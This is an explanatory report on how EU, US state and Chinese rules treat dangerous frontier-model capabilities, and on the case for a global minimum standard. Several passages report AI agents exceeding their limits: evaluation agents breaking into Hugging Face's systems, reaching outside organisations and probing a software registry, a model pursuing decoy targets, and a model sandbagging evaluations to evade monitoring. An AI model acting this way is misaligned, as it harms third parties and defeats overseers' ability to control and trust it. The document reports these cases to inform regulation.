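# Regional AI rules and a global minimum standard for dangerous model capabilities

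## What would a global minimum for dangerous AI capabilities be?

A global minimum, or floor, for dangerous AI capabilities is a small set of requirements that would apply to every developer of highly capable AI worldwide, though each region could still demand more. No such minimum exists in law. The European Union has a binding statute, the United States has a mix of state laws, export controls and company pledges, China has a series of administrative rules, and many other governments have issued only guidance. A global minimum is a middle position between a binding worldwide halt on training the most advanced AI and the view that fragmented rules are permanent and the world can live with them.

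### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is a model ability that could contribute to mass harm. Most concern is about cyberattacks, models acting beyond human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model can have such an ability and never use it because its developer trained it to refuse or filters block the answer. Attention centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. Developers and governments examine them with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

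The best independent evidence concerns cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires a chain of 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that a model from the American company Anthropic was the first to complete the whole chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved simulation in 3 of 10. The simulated networks had no active defenders, AISI supplied the initial access, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the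 model could attack a well-defended organisation.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties levels of danger to safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and linked them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. This evidence deserves some caution because it comes from the developer, which has reason to overstate the model's capabilities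 to improve its reputation and to understate them to avoid delay.

The findings on chemical and biological weapons are more guarded. Anthropic (2026) treats its model Claude Opus 5.5 as able to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This is more a precaution than a measurement, since the company wrote of a closely related model that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 falls short of its higher threshold for novel weapons. Experts who tested the model found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users from outside the field failed to notice.

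Control is harder to test. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and planted decoy targets around them. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none. Astra's result is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

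### Weights, compute and two sorts of threshold

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it not to refuse requests. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The developer can't control downloaded copies by tightening filters or closing accounts.

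Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the individual weights, and a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 comes from counting. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the training procedure works out the correction. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens thus needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Some models activate only part of their weights for each token, and then only the active parameters count.)

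A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Its main advantage is that developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because two models trained with the same amount can have very different capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore treats the threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. Where to set it is a matter of judgement. A low threshold leaves a wide margin of safety but, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, burdens companies whose models turn out to be harmless. A threshold above the current frontier spares those companies, but legislators then have to keep moving it.

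A capability threshold is a level of measured dangerous ability at which a rule requires extra safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's two levels for weapons are examples. These thresholds track the dangers people worry about, but someone has to decide what counts as "significant" help or "many" hardened systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic gives a fairly precise numerical definition for the acceleration of AI research but no numbers in its other thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that "meaningful uplift", a stock phrase for help with biological weapons, identifies the right concern but lacks the quantities needed for consistent enforcement. This will be most difficult for regulators in different countries, who could test the same model in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

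### What a minimum leaves alone

A global minimum would require every region to apply the same basic rules to models that could help someone build a weapon, and would leave other subjects to each region. The European Union could keep its copyright duties and China its content rules. Full harmonisation would also require common rules on subjects such as privacy, copyright, discrimination and political speech, where governments disagree for reasons that technical arguments won't resolve. Under a global minimum, companies would still have to comply with several sets of rules, which would be a burden. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that harmonised safeguards for frontier models could help domestic regulators and give the industry stability. That argument covers only safeguards against severe risks, so a well-drafted minimum could provide much of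 the benefit.

The distinction between nonproliferation and denying technology to a rival causes more trouble in practice. Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from actors who do not yet have it, while denying technology to a rival means holding another state back for relative advantage. An export control, which requires a licence to send goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, can serve both purposes. It may keep advanced chips from a reckless developer or slow a competitor's entire industry, and the officials who write it may want both. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 is a fairly pure case of nonproliferation because it obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, whichever side those actors favour. The distinction matters for a global minimum because a government that believes the minimum is a disguised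 embargo has no reason to accept it.

### Regional regimes and where they act

A regional regime is the set of rules that a bloc, a major power or a coalition of states applies to AI within its reach. There are four kinds, and they differ most in what gives them force.

| Kind of regime | Example | Whom it reaches | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding bloc law | The European Union's AI Act | Companies that offer a model in the bloc, including foreign ones | Fines and restrictions on the market |
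| A major power's national rules with reach abroad | American export controls | Foreign companies that depend on American technology | Licences, penalties and loss of supply |
| Supply-chain coalition | Parallel Dutch, Japanese and American controls on chipmaking machines | Buyers of equipment that few countries produce | Each member's own licensing law |
| Non-binding regional guidance | The AI governance guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations | Companies and ministries that choose to follow it | Reputation |

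Rules of any kind can apply at training, export or deployment. During training, a government can require a developer to report a large run, test the model before the run ends and protect the weights from theft. Export controls can cover chips and weights, and may also cover remote access, which means using chips in another company's data centre, often abroad, without owning them. At deployment, when customers or the public get to use the model, a government can require evaluations and safeguards or forbid the release.

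Deployment is the most visible of these points and the easiest to regulate, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so a rule on public release would not have covered it. OpenAI responded at the training stage. It paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer, until it had set stricter requirements for the environments they ran in.

### The Seoul promise

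Governments came closest to a shared definition of danger at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from models able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons, and from models able or inclined to evade human oversight by deception or by replicating without human permission. They did not list cyberattack, which looks odd after the results of 2026. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

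In the statement, the ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify the points at which risk would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. This is softer than the promise to set common thresholds that people often remember, and softer than the commitment to develop them that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported.

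A day earlier, 16 companies had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. The signatories listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* include Zhipu, a Chinese developer whose government had not accepted such limits.

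Many of the companies later published thresholds, but the governments never agreed on any. France turned the next summit, in February 2025, towards investment and innovation, and the British defence institute RUSI, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, described discussions of risk there as "not so much deprioritised as excised". AISI and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) still convened experts on thresholds in Paris. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, their account of the meeting, contrasts AI with aviation, where the American regulator limits the chance of catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants doubted that anyone could set such a figure for technology as new and general as AI, although some objected that nuclear power was also new when its regulation began.

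*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that there was still no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds by January 2026. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked United Nations members to explore an institution that would convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Their text does not specify the thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories.

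That leaves the companies' own thresholds, and the release of Astra illustrates how they work. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, led the assessment, concluded that its safeguards were sufficient and released the model two days after announcing the rating, with tighter limits on access to the model's most advanced cyber functions. This appears consistent with the Seoul commitments, which permit release once the risk is sufficiently mitigated. But a developer elsewhere could reach the same level of capability under a looser definition, or none, and governments would have no agreed grounds to object.

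### Four tests of a working minimum

Whether a proposed minimum would hold depends on four things.

1. No major developer can avoid it by location. Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of moving an activity to a jurisdiction because its rules are weaker. A floor that binds developers in California and Paris but not in Hangzhou or Abu Dhabi invites it. Small developers matter less here, at least until dangerous capabilities become cheap to build.

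2. Authorities accept evidence across borders. The formal version is mutual recognition, an agreement by which one authority accepts another's tests or certificates as its own. Without something like it, each bloc must repeat every evaluation or take foreign developers at their word.

3. Someone detects breaches. A developer that hides a training run, or a state that helps it to do so, must face a reasonable chance of discovery by a party that does not depend on that developer's own reports.

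4. Breaches have consequences. These could be fines, loss of access to chips or exclusion from a market. They have to be large enough to outweigh the advantage of cheating, and they have to reach developers whose home government would rather protect them.

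## What does the European Union require of the most capable models?

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Most of the Act concerns other things, such as a ban on manipulative systems and rules for software that sorts job applicants. Only a few articles set duties for the most capable models, and the European Commission, the bloc's executive, enforces them through its AI Office.

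### How a model comes under the rules

The EU's AI Act bases its requirements for a model largely on training compute. According to *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office counts a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model matches or exceeds the most advanced models and classes it as having "systemic risk". Training a 500-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes about six times that much compute.

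The definitions accompanying Article 55 describe systemic risk as a risk specific to what the most capable models can do. It must have a significant impact on the European market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, rights or society at scale. This definition covers much more than dangerous capabilities, including threats to fundamental rights that a global minimum would leave to each region.

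The EU presumes that a model trained with compute above the threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, using criteria such as the model's benchmark results and number of users.

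The provider's first duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it. The duty can therefore arise before training ends. Article 55 of the Act then adds four more:

- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development.
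- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

None of these duties sets a numerical limit on a model's capabilities. The Act does not specify how much help with a pathogen is too much, or what a developer must do once a model can break into a hardened network.

Below the threshold, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary, as the Arabic news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Above the threshold, open-weight models are not exempt, and Article 55 applies in full. A developer can evaluate an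 open-weight model as thoroughly as any other before release, but mitigating its risks is harder once anyone can download it.

### The Code of Practice

The detail comes from a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following it. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that a signatory must always examine.

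For CBRN weapons, the test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do, at any step from design to use. For cyberattacks, which the ministers at Seoul had left off their list, the concern is large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the drafters connect it with deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The fourth risk is harmful manipulation.

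For each risk, the signatory defines tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. It decides what would make the risk unacceptable, evaluates the model against the tiers, and sends the AI Office a report with its reasoning by the time the model goes on the market. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

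But each signatory still sets its own tiers. OpenAI, for example, defines what counts as "Critical", though a regulator can now question that definition and ask whether the company kept to it. European law contains no common capability threshold that a global minimum standard could copy.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

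A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Article 55's second paragraph requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention outside evaluators. The Code explicitly commits signatories to using them, with some exceptions, so a company that has not signed has more room to argue that its own tests are enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has however described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, according to the Portuguese newspaper ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

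### Where the law stops

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A model on general sale remains covered if an army also buys it, but a system built only for a defence ministry is outside the Act, however capable it is.

The Act also does not apply to a model that its developer never offers in the Union. A company in Hangzhou or San Francisco could train a model using far more than 10²⁵ FLOP, sell it only at home and have no obligations to the Commission.

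The most disputed limit on the Act's scope concerns research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, points to two provisions. Article 2(8) excludes research and development before market placement, and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Whether the Act applies to models at this stage became an urgent question after the Hugging Face break-in and tests in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations.

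Commission officials have given at least three answers about when the duties apply to a model. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the broadest, that they apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave a narrower answer in an AFP story, which The New Indian Express published as *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* He said that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The narrowest answer, under which the duty to prevent an escape begins only after the escape has happened, came from an unnamed official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable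 if the model escapes and affects the European market.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act, told AFP that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

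The text partly supports both views on whether these duties apply before a model is released. The notification duty makes little sense unless it can apply to a model in development, and Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from development. But the duties fall on providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market. The most natural way to reconcile these provisions is to hold a developer that sells a model in Europe responsible for how it managed the risks during training and testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a similar view from people familiar with the Commission's plans, who said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

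That argument is weaker for a model that a company keeps to itself. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties should not apply to a developer's own model used purely for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could therefore use its strongest model for months to write code or run experiments with few or no European duties, which is a serious gap for a minimum standard meant to prevent loss of control.

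### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model on the European market or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so it is the one that applies to the largest developers.

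The rules on access are unusually strong on paper. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can demand a model's source code and weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious harm, it can block a model from the market on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings.

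So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. More than 30 companies received them, some of them Chinese. Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety and about 20 got questions on copyright and training data, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*.

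The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further. Both companies volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early November the Office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

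Incident reporting has already shown a weakness. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had targeted in May. Independent security researchers revealed the incident and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation.

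OpenAI may have a legal defence. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and an agent that probes a registry without doing damage may cause none of these. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Virkkunen admitted in November that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said that companies do not always know what their agents are doing. A regulator that depends on developers' reports will therefore miss incidents that the developers do not notice.

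Staffing limits how much the AI Office can check for itself. AFP put its workforce at around 125. Pisonero Hernández counted 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 must assess the safety of models from around ten companies, some of which release several a year. Benifei wants more technical staff and stronger political backing for the Office.

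The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, did not change the date for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models, and enforcement began as scheduled. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

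### Does the rest of the world follow?

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford used the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt European rules worldwide because following one strict standard is cheaper than following several. The effect depends partly on a market too valuable to leave and a product that is hard to split into regional versions.

A developer usually trains a frontier model once and sells the same weights in many countries. If, to satisfy the European Commission, it tests whether the model can help someone make biological weapons or protects the weights from theft, customers in the United States and Japan benefit too. Almost all the large American developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which suggests that the European market is valuable enough for them to accept such duties.

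Signing the Code is weak evidence that a company changed its behaviour, however. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks with capability thresholds in 2023, before the Seoul commitments and well before the Code. The Code may largely require what these companies were already doing, though a regulator can now hold them to it. A developer changing its practices outside Europe because of the Act would be better evidence. Regnier told AFP that the rules had already forced providers to hand information to regulators, but he declined to give details.

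Release is much easier to vary by region. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from users based in the EU while offering them elsewhere. A large company will therefore sometimes give up European users. But the dispute was mainly over data protection and training data, so it is little evidence of how companies will respond to Article 55.

The case of Mythos, Anthropic's cyber-capable model, is more troubling for the Commission. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the EU waited months to test the model after American export control orders, AFP reported. An EU official said this could happen again. The obstacle was the developer's home government, and European market rules give the EU little leverage over it. President Donald Trump also accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, which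 makes any fine politically riskier.

The European market therefore probably spreads some testing and security practices to companies that want to sell there. It gives the Commission much less influence over when a model is available for testing, and almost none over a developer that doesn't need European customers.

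## What do American and Chinese rules require, and what do all three share?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have to satisfy the European Commission, but no federal statute in the United States sets safety duties for their models. The binding American rules come from three states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties begin only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). China has national rules, but they grew mostly out of concern about what chatbots might tell the public.

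### Three states with one template

All three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which further train an existing model, in that count, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Most duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

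The revenue test spares small companies, but revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. A laboratory with rich investors and few customers could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and have few duties under California's law. It would have to publish a short report with each release, on matters such as the model's languages and intended uses, report critical incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a safety framework, and the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

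The laws concern "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
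- evade the control of its developer or user.

This is close to the list of dangers that a global minimum would cover, but it has gaps. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack on a power grid seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the model. The laws also exclude information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. This will probably cause disputes over biological weapons, because much of the relevant science is in published papers and a model may help mainly by collecting and explaining it.

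California law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights from theft. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. As under the European Code of Practice, the company chooses its own thresholds. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework, but the law does not let the state reject thresholds as too lax or stop a release.

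The state laws are clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that a company uses only internally. A company's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, even if they never sell the model.

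The rules on reporting incidents are weaker than their short deadlines suggest. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Otherwise, a developer whose frontier model was stolen would have no duty under this provision to tell the state.

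The laws do cover one kind of incident without physical harm. A developer must report when a model deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known injuries, so a developer's duty to report a similar incident could depend on whether the agents deceived the company that ran them.

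Under New York's version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law at the large developers' expense and can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. A large developer must also file a statement identifying its main owners before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. But New York dropped the whistleblower protection that California and Illinois both have.

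Illinois goes furthest on outside checks by requiring an annual independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two laws. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026). The Senate's version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

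The audit covers the company's compliance with the law, including whether it followed its own framework. The auditor does not have to test the model, so a company that carefully follows a weak framework could pass. Still, an auditor might find that a company had skipped a promised evaluation, which a regulator relying on published summaries would probably miss.

State penalties are small compared with Europe's. California can recover up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million. The state laws rely more on publicity, the threat of a lawsuit and the embarrassment of a public finding that a company broke its commitments than on fines.

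*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes stricter proposals that failed. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters. An early version of New York's law would have required developers to withhold high-risk models, but legislators removed that duty before the final text. The requirements that survived resemble what the leading companies were already doing.

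Three states can still set rules for most of the industry. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate these states account for about 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the states' similar laws a de facto national compliance standard. Much of what these laws require is also hard to confine to one state. For example, people anywhere can read a safety framework that a company publishes for California.

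### Washington's position

The Trump administration wants Congress to override these laws. In 2025 Congress considered a 10-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch national law that would displace state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the companies still have to comply until a court blocks these laws or Congress overrides them.

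A federal law that overrides state AI laws might still keep much of what they require. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would displace state laws on AI development for three years, but CSIS found that its rules for frontier models have the same main elements as the state laws. The effect on safety would depend especially on whether Congress kept Illinois' audits and the duty to report on internal use.

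The states have also prepared for federal rules. California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A company that chooses to follow the federal standard violates state law if it then fails to meet it. Because that standard can be a guidance document as well as a statute, California could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against companies that opt into it.

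The administration has become more worried about the most capable models since Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a process that would release models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June was much softer, and lets companies voluntarily give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, has agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

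The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promises internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that no one can enforce it in court.

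The accord's promise of an auditor applies to companies in every state and could take effect before Illinois' audits do. But the accord sets no capability threshold and has no penalty, and a company could leave when it became inconvenient. The accord doesn't displace the state statutes because it is a pledge rather than a law.

### China's rules for public services

China regulates generative AI mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, regardless of how much compute was used in training. A small chatbot with a large audience therefore has more duties under them than a very large model used only in a laboratory.

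In China, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this works much like a licence. The provider submits its test results and a description of its training data to the provincial cyberspace office, which examines the application and passes it to the national regulator. The service can open to the public once cleared. Neither the EU nor any American state requires such approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale.

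China's standards committee, TC260, set out the basic requirements in a 2024 technical document that later became the basis for a national standard. The document lists 31 risks under five headings, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of other people's rights. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.

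These are firm numerical limits, which Western rules on dangerous capabilities lack. But a model that avoids forbidden subjects could pass and still be able to help an expert alter a virus or break into a hardened network. The Interim Measures prohibit content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, which would cover many requests for weapons instructions. However, this rule applies only to the service's output to users and does not require the developer to find out what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

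The difference in emphasis on content is not new. In an earlier comparison of 11 AI rulebooks, Fritz and Giardini found that China and the EU both required providers to prevent discrimination and protect data, but China added content moderation while the EU added human oversight. Their detailed duties differed even where they shared a goal.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first published in 2024 and updated in September 2025, covers extreme risks: the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, the use of AI in cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control. These risks overlap heavily with the European and American lists. The framework recommends that developers screen sensitive weapons material out of their training data and keep humans in charge of important decisions. However, it is guidance, with no penalties and no measured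 level of capability at which a developer must stop.

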